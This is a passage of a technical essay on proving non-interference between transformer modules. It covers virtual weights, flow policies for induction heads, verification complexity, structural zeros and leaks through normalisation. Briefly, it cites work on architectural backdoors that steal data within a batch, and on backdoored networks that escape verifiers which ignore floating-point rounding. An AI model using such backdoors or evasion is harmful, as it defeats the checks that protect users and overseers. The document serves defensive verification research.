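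If we remove the module that writes along (0, 1), the stream becomes (a + c, c). A reader with the row (1, −1) recovers exactly a, and a reader with the row (0, 1) recovers exactly c. The separation is exact because each reader's row is orthogonal to the write direction of the module it doesn't read, even though the two write directions are 45 degrees apart.

| Write directions | Pairwise meet only at zero | Independent | Orthogonal | Rows that read each amount alone |
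|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | yes | no | no | none |
| (1, 0), (1, 1) | yes | yes | no | (1, −1), (0, 1) |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

In the general case, let W be the matrix formed by placing the writing matrices side by side. If its columns are linearly independent, its pseudoinverse R = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ satisfies R W = I, where I is the identity matrix. The rows of R that belong to module i then recover o_i exactly, with no contribution from any other module. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) also uses the pseudoinverse to describe how a later head decodes what an earlier head stored.

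Readings are more sensitive to noise when the write directions are independent but not orthogonal. Suppose each coordinate of the stream has an independent random error with variance σ². A reading with the row (1, 0) then has error variance σ², while one with the row (1, −1) has 2σ². For two write directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the rows that separate them have length 1/sin θ, and the standard deviation of the error grows by the same factor. This factor is about 1.4 at 45 degrees, 5.8 at 10 degrees and 57 at 1 degree.

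Apart from noise, the difference between independent and orthogonal subspaces depends only on the choice of coordinates. We can apply any invertible matrix M to the stream if we replace every W with M W and every R with R M⁻¹. The products R_j W_i stay the same, and so does the model's behaviour, as long as there is no normalisation. For example, the matrix that maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − x₂, x₂) keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the two vectors become orthogonal. We can make any set of independent subspaces orthogonal in the same way.

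Separate write subspaces are neither sufficient nor necessary for non-interference. A module can read from two orthogonal subspaces at once, so it can still be affected by a module it should ignore. Two modules can also safely write along the same direction if no module that must ignore either of them reads from that direction.

### Why an induction head needs a flow policy

Setting all virtual weights between modules to zero would satisfy every condition so far, but the network could no longer compute in several steps. For example, it would lose induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only transformers. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. If "cat sat" has appeared once and the current token is "cat", the head predicts "sat".

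This takes two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it into the stream. The position of "sat" now also holds the information that "cat" came before it.
2. At the current "cat", the second head forms a query, which amounts to a search for positions preceded by "cat".
3. The second head compares this query with the keys at earlier positions. The key at "sat" matches, because it contains what the first head wrote there.
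4. The second head attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

The third step requires the key part of the virtual weight between the heads to be nonzero. With total separation, the key at "sat" would depend only on the embedding at that position, so the second head would have no information about which token came before. Elhage and colleagues observe that a two-layer attention-only model without such composition is just a one-layer model with extra heads.

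Musat and colleagues describe the same mechanism at the level of individual weights, in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. They assume the heads write to mutually orthogonal subspaces. Their theory allows 28 kinds of elementary operation, but training concentrated on four. One connects the current token directly to a memorised partner. The other three form the induction head, and in one of those three, the second head's key reads from the subspace the first head writes to. Orthogonal write subspaces are therefore compatible with composition, provided later modules may read from them.

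We need a flow policy that permits only the required connections. The following policy is enough for the induction head if the embedding keeps tokens and positions in separate subspaces.

| Writer | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Position part of the embedding | Query and key of head 1 |
| Token part of the embedding | Value of head 1; query and value of head 2 |
| Head 1 | Key of head 2 |
| Head 2 | Unembedding |

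All other virtual weights can be zero. For example, head 1 must not write anything that head 2's value matrix reads, or head 2 would copy "cat" from the position of "sat" along with "sat". The policy treats a head's query, key and value as three separate readers, which makes it more precise than a policy for whole heads. But head 1 still influences head 2's output, because the key helps to decide which token head 2 copies. The zero virtual weight between head 1 and head 2's value matrix guarantees only that head 2 doesn't copy head 1's output.

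Someone has to choose the policy, and it can't be reliably inferred from a trained model. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was between the keys of some second-layer heads and a single first-layer head. After fixing a bug in the code that measured composition, they still found this connection, but they also found that two of the induction heads relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. A policy based on the original measurements would have cut the second connection.

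Copying all the large virtual weights into the policy would make the opposite mistake. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream and no normalisation. The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favours "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The weight makes predictions worse whenever it has an effect, and it probably arises because the model has to fit so many connections into so few dimensions.

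Choosing the policy before training also means choosing which modules will work together. In a transformer with three layers and one head in each, any two of the heads can form an induction head, so there are three possible pairs. Musat and colleagues found that the pair that emerges depends on the initial weights. For example, the pair in the first two layers seemed to need a large initial value for a connection that it doesn't use. A policy that permitted only one pair would fix the pair in advance, but that pair might not learn as easily as the one that would have emerged without the policy.

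Single heads may also be the wrong units for a policy. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that what look like single attention functions are often spread over several heads. They trained 100,000 simpler features, each able to draw on several heads, to replace an attention layer of an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found signs of functions spread over different layers. Representing layers 4 and 10 together took about half as many active features as representing them separately.

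The conditions extend easily to groups of heads. One group doesn't influence another if no path leads from any head in the first to any head in the second. But if functions overlap, a single head may belong to several groups, and it needs the permissions of every group it belongs to.

### Does separation logic add anything?

The rule of constancy fails for pointers because two of them can refer to the same location during a run. In a transformer, W is fixed after training, so a module's write subspace is the same for every text. The rule is therefore sound for modules without modification, provided we use P W = 0 as the test for no change.

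Overlapping directions resemble aliases, because writing along (0, 0, 1, 0) changes what a module reads along (0, 0, 1, 1), just as writing through one pointer changes what a program reads through its alias. But the overlap between directions is present in every run, and we can calculate it in advance by multiplying two matrices. It also varies in degree, whereas two pointers either refer to the same cell or don't.

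Some program logics already replace the test of variable names with a semantic condition. For example, the Isabelle/HOL proofs behind *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026) use a semantic counterpart of the condition that the command modifies no variable in the frame. For the residual stream, the counterpart is P W = 0.

The frame rule proper is also valid for modules. Write f for the function that a module applies to the stream, and let z be any vector with R z = 0. Then

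f(y + z) = y + z + W g(R y) = f(y) + z

The module acts on y as if z weren't there, and leaves z unchanged. This is locality, with vector addition in place of heap combination. *Convolution, Separation and Concurrency* (2014) derives the frame rule algebraically for any program whose effect is local in the corresponding sense.

To define a separating conjunction for the stream, we could choose independent subspaces that together span it. Every stream vector then splits into one part per subspace in exactly one way, and p ∗ r can mean that p and r describe parts in different subspaces. The subspaces must be independent as a whole, not just in pairs. Any two of the lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at zero, but a vector in the plane can be split among all three in many ways. For sets of memory cells, being disjoint in pairs is enough. Once chosen, the subspaces behave like variables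 with fixed names, which the rule of constancy already handles. For modules with fixed write subspaces, separation logic therefore adds little beyond convenient notation.

The frame condition becomes more useful when it covers only what a module writes on a particular input. Module B in the example subtracts the fourth coordinate from the third only if the fourth is positive. If a precondition guarantees that the fourth coordinate is zero or negative, B writes nothing, so even its harmful version leaves A's result intact. The same idea could help with feed-forward layers. Their columns usually span the whole stream, so the general frame condition protects nothing. But if a precondition guarantees that certain neurons are inactive, we can ignore their columns and protect every direction orthogonal to the rest. This works only if inactive neurons output exactly zero. The directions a layer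 writes to then depend on the state, as do the cells a program writes to.

The rule of constancy is also too weak for statements about statistical independence. If a module copies a secret into a part of the stream that was independent of it, every statement about the secret's value stays true, but the two are no longer independent. Versions of separation logic for probabilistic programs use ∗ for independence, so *On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)* (2024) has both a constancy rule and a frame rule. *Safety, Relative Tightness and the Probabilistic Frame Rule* (2025) keeps the usual condition that the program doesn't modify the frame's variables and adds two more, one of which concerns the variables that the program may read before it writes to them. A proof that the secret stays in its own part of a transformer's stream must likewise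 restrict what modules read as well as what they write.

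## Can the separation be proved for a given network?

Virtual weights show whether one module can read what another writes, but we ultimately care about a behavioural property, that one module's output never changes because of the other. A semantic check tests this directly by determining whether any two runs of the network could differ in the forbidden way. A structural check uses only the weights or the graph of operations to determine whether there is any route through which the influence could pass.

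### Semantic checks

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies the two-run definition of non-interference to a network N with public and secret inputs. N satisfies it if

x_P = x′_P implies N(x) = N(x′)

for all real input vectors x and x′, where x_P stands for the public coordinates of x. To apply this to modules, we can cut a model open after module i, treat the numbers that i computes as secret inputs, and treat the rest of the stream as public. N(x) is then whatever module j computes. If the flow policy lets i influence j through a module m, we also make m's output a public input, since holding it fixed leaves only the forbidden routes.

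Wurm reduces the problem to checking whether two networks compute the same function, which verification tools already handle. He takes two copies of N and extends each to accept the public inputs p and two sets of secret inputs, s and s′. The first copy computes N(p, s) and the second computes N(p, s′). The copies are equivalent exactly when N(p, s) = N(p, s′) for all p, s and s′, which is the definition of non-interference.

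Program verification has used self-composition for two decades to check properties that compare two runs of a program. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) writes it as a Hoare triple about a program C followed by C′, a copy of C with renamed variables. If every public variable equals its copy before the two run, the same must hold afterwards. A single run of the doubled program represents two runs of the original, so tools that can reason about only one run at a time can check the property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies self-composition to neural networks, where a counterexample is a pair of runs.

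Until recently, the standard language for giving problems to neural network solvers could refer to only one network, so users had to merge the two copies into a single file first. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that lets users declare that two networks come from the same file. A solver can then reuse results about one copy for the other.

Finding the answer may still take a very long time. Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a list of the neurons active in each copy. With that list fixed, both copies are linear, and linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds two inputs that agree on the public part and give different outputs. "Complete"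 means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield one for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

To show that the problem is this hard, Wurm turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of m clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Deciding that no such choice exists is a well-known co-NP-complete problem. The network works as follows:

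1. It has one input z per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A few neurons compute 2z − 1 for the variable and 1 − 2z for its negation, and cut both values off below 0 and above 1.
2. For each clause, the network adds the three values and cuts the sum off at 1.
3. It adds up the clauses, subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU.

If some choice satisfies all m clauses, the output there is m − (m − 1) = 1. When every input is ½, the output is 0 because every value in step 1 is 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, at least one clause contributes 0 at every input, since rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers a clause's contribution, so the output is 0 everywhere. If all the inputs are secret, non-interference requires the output to be constant, which is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

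This result is about the worst case, and a solver may be quick on a particular network. The result covers only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. An attention head multiplies parts of its input together and applies a softmax, so the problem falls outside the class that Wurm places in co-NP.

### Structural checks

A structural check of the virtual weights takes much less computation. The 156 heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small form 11,298 pairs of an earlier and a later module, and each pair needs one matrix product. The last step is to search the resulting graph for paths. The check is sound because, if there is no path from i to j, the induction in the previous section proves that i can't influence j.

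However, it rejects some harmless networks. Suppose two neurons in a feed-forward layer both read the number z, and one writes along a direction w while the other writes along −w. Together they add

ReLU(z) w − ReLU(z) w = 0

to the stream, whatever z is. No module can influence anything through this pair. But both neurons have a nonzero virtual weight with the module that wrote z, and with any module that reads along w, so the graph contains a path.

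We could repair this case by merging neurons with equal rows before the check, but no such repair works for every case. Given an unsatisfiable formula, Wurm's construction produces a network whose output is always 0 even though it is connected to the inputs. A check that accepted exactly the harmless networks and always finished quickly would solve a co-NP-complete problem, so unless P = NP, any fast and sound check must reject some harmless networks.

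### The Batch Isolation Checker

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents the Batch Isolation Checker, a structural check that works on complete, published models. It checks the separation between users instead of between modules. To use its hardware more efficiently, a server often runs the model on a batch of requests from several users at once. Each user's output should still depend only on that user's input, and the checker tries to prove this before the model is deployed.

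The checker follows the model's graph of operators, such as additions and matrix multiplications. For every array of numbers in the graph, it keeps an array of labels with the same shape. It first labels each user's input with that user's number and the model's weights with a neutral label. At the end, every number in a user's output must carry that user's label and no other.

Storing the full set of users that may have influenced each number would take a lot of memory. Küchler and colleagues observe that it is enough to distinguish four states, and they do so with the smallest label, the largest label and a flag for randomness.

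| What the number depends on | Smallest label | Largest label | Random flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user, fixed (for example a weight) | +∞ | −∞ | no |
| No user, random | +∞ | −∞ | yes |
| User 2 only | 2 | 2 | yes or no |
| Users 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 | yes or no |

When an operator combines two numbers, the result gets the smaller of their smallest labels and the larger of their largest, and it is flagged as random if either number was. A number from user 2 multiplied by a weight still has the labels 2 and 2. Adding a number from user 5 changes them to 2 and 5. Adding a number from user 3 then leaves the labels unchanged, so they don't show exactly which users contributed, but two different labels already indicate a leak. No later operation can make the labels equal again, so the checker would also reject a model that added another user's ReLU(z) and then subtracted it.

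The rules for most operators are simple. ReLU passes on the label of its input, and addition combines labels number by number. Matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the numbers that go into each result. An operator that only rearranges an array rearranges the labels in the same way. Operators that look up or overwrite entries by position need their own rules. The checker can follow the actual lookup if the position is fixed, but a position flagged as random could be anywhere in the array. This kind of tracking can amount to a proof because a model's graph has so little branching. In ordinary software, complicated branching usually limits it to finding possible leaks.

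Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It proved 361 free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result. No file took longer than 30 minutes. A file had to pass several preparatory steps before the check could run, and the checker needed a rule for every operator in it.

All 269 leaks came from one operator, which performs dynamic quantisation. It stores numbers as 8-bit integers, with a step size calculated from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. Suppose one user's numbers lie between 0 and 1. On their own, they would get a step of 1/255, and a value of 0.1 would barely change. If another user's request in the same batch contains the number 100, the step becomes about 0.39 and the 0.1 rounds to 0. The second user's input has changed the first user's result, although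 no operator copies data from one user to the other. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be hard to exploit. But nobody had put it there on purpose, and a reader looking only for direct connections between users would probably miss it.

A proof from the checker holds only for the input sizes it was run with, so every size used in deployment needs its own check. The checker can't handle models in which an array's size depends on the data. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph into machine instructions correctly, and it doesn't cover indirect channels such as timing.

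This method labels individual numbers, so to use it for modules we would have to choose coordinates in which each subspace is its own block. In the four-dimensional example, the harmless version of module B changes the first two coordinates but not their sum. A checker with one label per coordinate would mark both coordinates, and therefore their sum, as depending on B. The rule for matrix multiplication would also have to ignore inputs with a weight of exactly zero, or every block would soon have every label.

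### Structural zeros and floating-point arithmetic

Ordinary training almost never gives a virtual weight of exactly zero. For one row r of R_j and one column w of W_i, the requirement r · w = 0 is a single equation in the 2d numbers that make up r and w. Its solutions form a thin surface among all possible values, and a slight change to almost any one of the numbers makes the product nonzero. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the prediction error, and nothing in that process favors an exact zero. Adding a penalty on the square of r · w generally doesn't produce one either, because the penalty's gradient fades as the product approaches zero while the gradient of the prediction error generally doesn't, so the two tend to balance at a small nonzero value.

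We therefore need structural zeros for exact proofs. These are weights that the architecture fixes at zero before training. We divide the coordinates of the stream into blocks and let each module write only to certain blocks and read only from certain blocks. Each entry of the virtual weight R_j W_i is a sum over the coordinates of a weight in R_j times a weight in W_i. If j reads from no block that i writes to, every term has a factor of zero, so R_j W_i stays zero however training changes the other weights. The transformer design by Friedman and colleagues keeps its variables separate in essentially this way.

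A proof that relies on structural zeros also remains valid when the other weights change. In general, proving a property for all weights within given bounds is harder than proving it for one set of weights. Wurm shows that checking a safety property of a ReLU network for all such weights is as hard as showing that certain systems of polynomial equations have no real solution, even if the weights may vary only slightly. The induction over layers avoids this difficulty because it uses only the positions of the zeros.

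All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a safety proof for real numbers doesn't carry over to a floating-point implementation. They cite one group that searches for inputs that violate the proved properties, and another that built networks with backdoors that escape detection if the verifier ignores rounding. Roy and colleagues allow real-number proofs in the new standard, but the user must explicitly request them and accept that they may be unsound.

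Rounding can let one module affect what another reads despite a zero virtual weight, if that weight is zero only because terms cancel. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, the first two coordinates of the stream are 100 and −99, and a module reads their sum, 1. Another module adds 0.4 to the first coordinate and −0.4 to the second. In exact arithmetic these changes cancel and the sum stays the same. On this computer, 100.4 rounds to 100 and the second coordinate becomes −99.4, so the module reads 0.6.

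A structural zero doesn't rely on terms cancelling, because zero times any finite number is exactly zero, and adding zero leaves a coordinate unchanged. The separation should therefore be built into the coordinates the computer uses rather than a rotated version of them. The product is not zero if a module's output overflows to infinity, because zero times infinity is not a valid number in standard floating-point arithmetic. An implementation can avoid this by leaving the fixed zeros out of the matrix.

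Two runs of the same model on the same input may give slightly different results even when no module caused the difference. The sum of several floating-point numbers depends on the order of the additions, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that parallel hardware and automatic choices between algorithms can change that order. Exact equality between runs requires software that always performs the operations in the same order.

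### Proofs from contracts on subspaces

Once we have proved the separation, we can use assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies each module against its own contract. According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), one contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less, and any component that meets the first contract also meets the second.

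For a module, the assumption should concern only the numbers in its read subspace. The guarantee combines a statement about what the module writes with the module's frame condition. In the four-dimensional example, let s be the sum of the first two coordinates when module A runs, and let B have a structural zero in the third coordinate. The proof that module C receives s takes three steps:

1. We verify A alone. If the third coordinate is 0 and the first two are not negative, the third coordinate is s afterwards.
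2. We carry the statement "the third coordinate is s" past B by the frame condition, without examining what B computes.
3. We verify C alone, on the assumption that the third coordinate is s.

If neither the embedding nor any earlier module writes to the third coordinate, A's assumption that it starts at 0 follows in the same way. The layers run in a fixed order, so there can't be circular arguments in which two components each rely on the other's guarantee.

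Verifying the modules separately can greatly reduce the number of combinations a solver has to consider. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so for two modules of 20 neurons each, a solver may in the worst case have to consider 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Verified separately, the modules have 2^20 combinations each, or about two million in total. The proof still holds if B is retrained with the same structural zeros. After retraining A, we have to repeat only the first step, as long as the new A meets a contract that refines the old one.

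Existing tools could check such contracts for small modules. The new standard by Roy and colleagues allows a query to refer to values in the middle of a network, which the old version didn't. A solver can search for an input on which a module's assumption is true and its guarantee is false. If no such input exists, the module meets its contract.

An ordinary contract can't express non-interference, because non-interference compares two runs. *Hypercontracts* (2021) generalises contracts to cover such properties. With structural zeros we mostly don't need the generalisation, since the frame condition relates the stream before and after a module within one run, and the graph argument proves non-interference.

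Even with separation, someone still has to write the contracts that state what the numbers in each subspace should mean, which is difficult for a trained model. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar gap at a network's inputs and outputs, where engineers want to write specifications about speeds and distances but the network handles vectors that are often hard to interpret.

### What published compositional verification offers

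Recent work on combining proofs mostly treats a neural network as indivisible. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) splits the safety proof for a machine with a neural controller into two parts. A specialised solver proves that the network has a property ψ. A proof assistant then shows that the machine is safe with any controller that has ψ.

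In their running example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The property ψ is that if the current and previous sensor readings, a and b, both lie between −3.25 and 3.25, then the network's output plus 2a − b lies between −1.25 and 1.25. From ψ, Daggitt and colleagues prove in each of four proof assistants that the car never leaves the road. But the contract covers only the network as a whole. They say that a neural network "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition", because its internal numbers have no meaning that a person could reason about. A network with a fixed subspace for each module would be at least a partial exception.

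The contracts in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also apply to whole components, such as a network that recognises objects. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines contracts that hold only with some confidence. If independent checks establish two contracts with confidence c₁ and c₂, both hold with confidence of at least c₁c₂. This works well for a few components, but for a transformer with 156 modules at 99% each, the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 21%. The frame conditions would not add to this loss, since structural zeros hold with certainty.

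These methods could supply rules for combining contracts and solvers for checking them, but the architecture would have to provide the split into modules.

### Is exact non-interference the right property?

Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong specification for a trained model because any interference, however small, violates it. If the secret is correlated with anything else in the training data, the network will fail, usually by a margin far too small to matter. A semantic check of an ordinary trained model will therefore nearly always return "no", so we learn very little from it.

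The objection is convincing for models that are trained first and checked afterwards, but it has less force against structural zeros, which make the property exact whatever the training data. Wurm takes a similar view of monotonicity, the requirement that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. He considers it reasonable to build networks that are monotone by design, since this replaces a co-NP-complete check with a simple rule about the network's form.

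Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, achieve exact non-interference by design on a larger scale. They want a writing assistant to reveal nothing from documents that its current users are not allowed to read. One approach trains a separate model for each group of users, using only documents that everyone in the group may read. Another uses a single public model that looks up permitted documents when a user asks something. Both satisfy non-interference because the forbidden documents never enter the computation. Looking up documents gave more useful results.

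For models without structural zeros, Wurm proposes a version with a tolerance δ. Given two groups of inputs, such as those with and without some private attribute, every output that one group can produce must lie within δ of some output the other can produce, and vice versa. Because this condition involves both "for every" and "there is", the problem belongs to a class one level above co-NP, and he conjectures that it is among the hardest in that class.

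This version protects only against an observer who sees only the output. Suppose the public input p lies between 0 and 1, and the network returns p if the secret is 0 and 1 − p if it is 1. Both secrets can produce every output from 0 to 1, so the network passes with δ = 0. But anyone who knows p can work out the secret from the output, unless p is exactly ½. This matters for modules because a later module may well read the public part of the stream too.

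Wurm leaves open whether there is a useful property between the two that is no harder to check than exact non-interference. One candidate requires that any two inputs from a bounded set that agree on the public part give outputs that differ by at most δ in every coordinate. This condition contains no "there is", so the argument that puts exact non-interference in co-NP also applies to it. The network built from a logical formula shows that checking this property is also co-NP-hard. With every input limited to values between 0 and 1 and δ = ½, that network has the property exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, since otherwise its output takes both the values 0 and 1. Allowing this tolerance would make the property more realistic for trained models, but checking it would be just as hard in the worst case.

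## Does normalisation let separated modules influence each other?

So far, we have assumed that modules read the stream directly. In most transformers, each module reads a rescaled copy, and the scaling factor depends on every coordinate of the stream. A virtual weight of zero therefore no longer guarantees non-interference.

Two kinds of normalisation are common, LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, define them in essentially this way:

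LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates, σ is their standard deviation, and r is their root mean square, the square root of ‖x‖²/d. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. γ and β are learned in training and are then the same for every text. Both formulas omit a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm on the hypothesis that LayerNorm works because it rescales, not because it subtracts the mean. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

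### One scale factor per position

Suppose γ is 1 everywhere and module j reads the first two coordinates. If the stream is (3, 4, 0, 0), r is √(25/4) = 2.5, and j reads (1.2, 1.6). Module i then changes the last two coordinates from (0, 0) to (12, 0). The virtual weight R_j W_i is zero, but r rises to √(169/4) = 6.5, and j reads about (0.46, 0.62).

In general, we can absorb γ into the reading matrix, so that j reads R_j x / r. If R_j W_i = 0, module i can't change R_j x, but it can still change r. When the modules write to orthogonal blocks,

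r² = (‖x₁‖² + ‖x₂‖² + …)/d

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts of the stream in each block. What i writes therefore reaches j only through the length of the blocks that i writes to, and it multiplies everything j reads at that position by one positive number. In the example the number is 2.5/6.5, about 0.38, and the two readings keep their ratio of 3 to 4.

If the blocks are independent but not orthogonal, the length also depends on the angles between them. Without normalisation, we could always choose new coordinates that make independent subspaces orthogonal, but normalisation limits us to rotations and reflections because only they preserve length.

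A single factor can still change what a module does. A neuron that computes ReLU(z − 1) from the first reading outputs 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. In an attention head, the factor at each position scales the key there, so it can change where the head attends. If one coordinate of the stream always holds 1, as in Elhage and colleagues' method for handling biases, a module that reads this coordinate gets the factor itself, 1/r.

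With normalisation, the graph of possible influences has an arrow from practically every module to every later one. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) also point out that in existing models, each component affects almost every component downstream through the normalisation scale.

The frame condition still holds, however, in the usual "pre-norm" design, where the model rescales only the copy that a module reads and the module adds its output to the original stream. If P W = 0, P x stays the same. In the older "post-norm" design, the model normalises the stream itself after each addition, so the frame condition fails as well.

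*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) notes that OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 apply RMSNorm to the output of each attention or feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream. If a layer reads the raw stream, normalisation doesn't let other layers rescale its input. But the heads in an attention layer then share one output scale factor, so each head can change how much the others write to the stream.

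### What subtracting the mean adds

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean from every coordinate, which creates a second leak. For a row u of R_j and a column w of W_i, the effective virtual weight before the division is

u · w − (sum of u)(sum of w)/d

With u = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (0, 0, 1, 0), this is −1/4 instead of 0. In the example, LayerNorm turns the first two coordinates into about (0.70, 1.26) before i writes and (−0.39, −0.17) afterwards. Both signs change, which a positive scale factor alone cannot do.

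This leak is linear, so we can remove it exactly. If the embedding and every column of every writing matrix sum to zero, the mean is always zero and LayerNorm is the same as RMSNorm. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives general conditions under which the preceding linear layers can perform the subtraction. To keep the structural zeros, each column has to sum to zero within its own block, which uses up one dimension per block. Subtracting a column's mean from all its entries would instead turn (0, 0, 1, 0) into (−¼, −¼, ¾, −¼), which writes to every block.

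### How much trained models depend on the scale

Trained models appear to use the scale as a channel. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly along directions the unembedding barely reads. Their direct effect on the output is therefore small, but their effect through the final normalisation is significant. By increasing the stream's norm, such a neuron can shrink all the scores together and make the prediction less confident. Baroni and colleagues held each of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium at its average value, which made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm.

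*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that unusually large values in the stream, together with RMSNorm, rescale the other components.

Baroni and colleagues also measured how much the final normalisation distorts estimates of what a head contributes. For each head in GPT-2 small, they removed its output from the final stream and recorded the change in the score of the correct next token, then estimated the same change with the normalisation scale held fixed. The two figures differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect, compared with zero in the version without LayerNorm.

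The scale also matters in self-repair, where the rest of a model makes up for part of the loss when researchers remove a component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for a head with no modules after it. Suppose the correct token has score ℓ, the head contributes c of it, and the normalisation factor falls from S to S′ when we replace the head's output with one that contributes nothing. The score changes by

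(S/S′ − 1) ℓ − (S/S′) c

If ℓ is 10, c is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream and make S′ smaller than S.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero lowered the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text lowered the factor on about 91% of them. Across several models, they estimate that the final normalisation makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. They describe this figure as directional because the ratios behind it are noisy and they had to clip each one to between 0 and 100%.

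Later work finds that the final normalisation accounts for a smaller share of the recovery in one task, choosing the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that help GPT-2 XL do this. With ten heads removed, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost difference in score between the two names. Of this 0.97, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer and 0.51 from other modules, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21, and became slightly negative after about 140 heads were removed.

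These figures cover only the last normalisation step. If an earlier step changes what a later head reads, the result counts as that head's response. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three heads from GPT-2 small and held the normalisation factors at their original values. The eight known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling is not what activates them. Average growth among the other heads fell below zero, which shows that rescaling had made unrelated heads look more important than they were. A proof of separation has to exclude this kind of side effect.

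### Normalising each block separately

If we compute a separate normalisation factor for each block, a module's input depends only on the blocks it reads, and the earlier proof of non-interference holds again. In the example, RMSNorm on the first block alone gives about (0.85, 1.13), whatever the last two coordinates contain. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) uses a LayerNorm of this kind, with a separate mean and standard deviation for each head's dimensions.

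The flow policy then has to apply to whole blocks. Without normalisation, one module could safely write along (1, −1, 0, 0) while another read the sum of the first two coordinates, but with normalisation the write changes the length of the block they share, and therefore the reading. Block-wise normalisation also discards the size of each block, so a module would read practically the same numbers from a block containing (0.03, 0.04) as from one containing (3, 4). Blocks with very few coordinates lose almost all their information. With LayerNorm, a block of two coordinates can convey only which of them is larger.

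Other shared normalisation factors need the same treatment. Some models normalise the queries and keys in an attention layer, sometimes with a single factor for all heads. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) shows that this compresses a head with less than an equal share of the total magnitude relative to its neighbours. Normalising each head separately removes this dependence between heads.

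Some evidence suggests that separate normalisation needn't harm training. *Attention Sink in Transformers* reports that applying RMSNorm separately to each head's output makes pre-training converge significantly faster. This evidence is indirect because the normalisation is applied to head outputs, not to the residual stream. Kerce and Fox's comparisons of ways to mix heads all use block-wise normalisation, so they don't show how much harm it does by itself.

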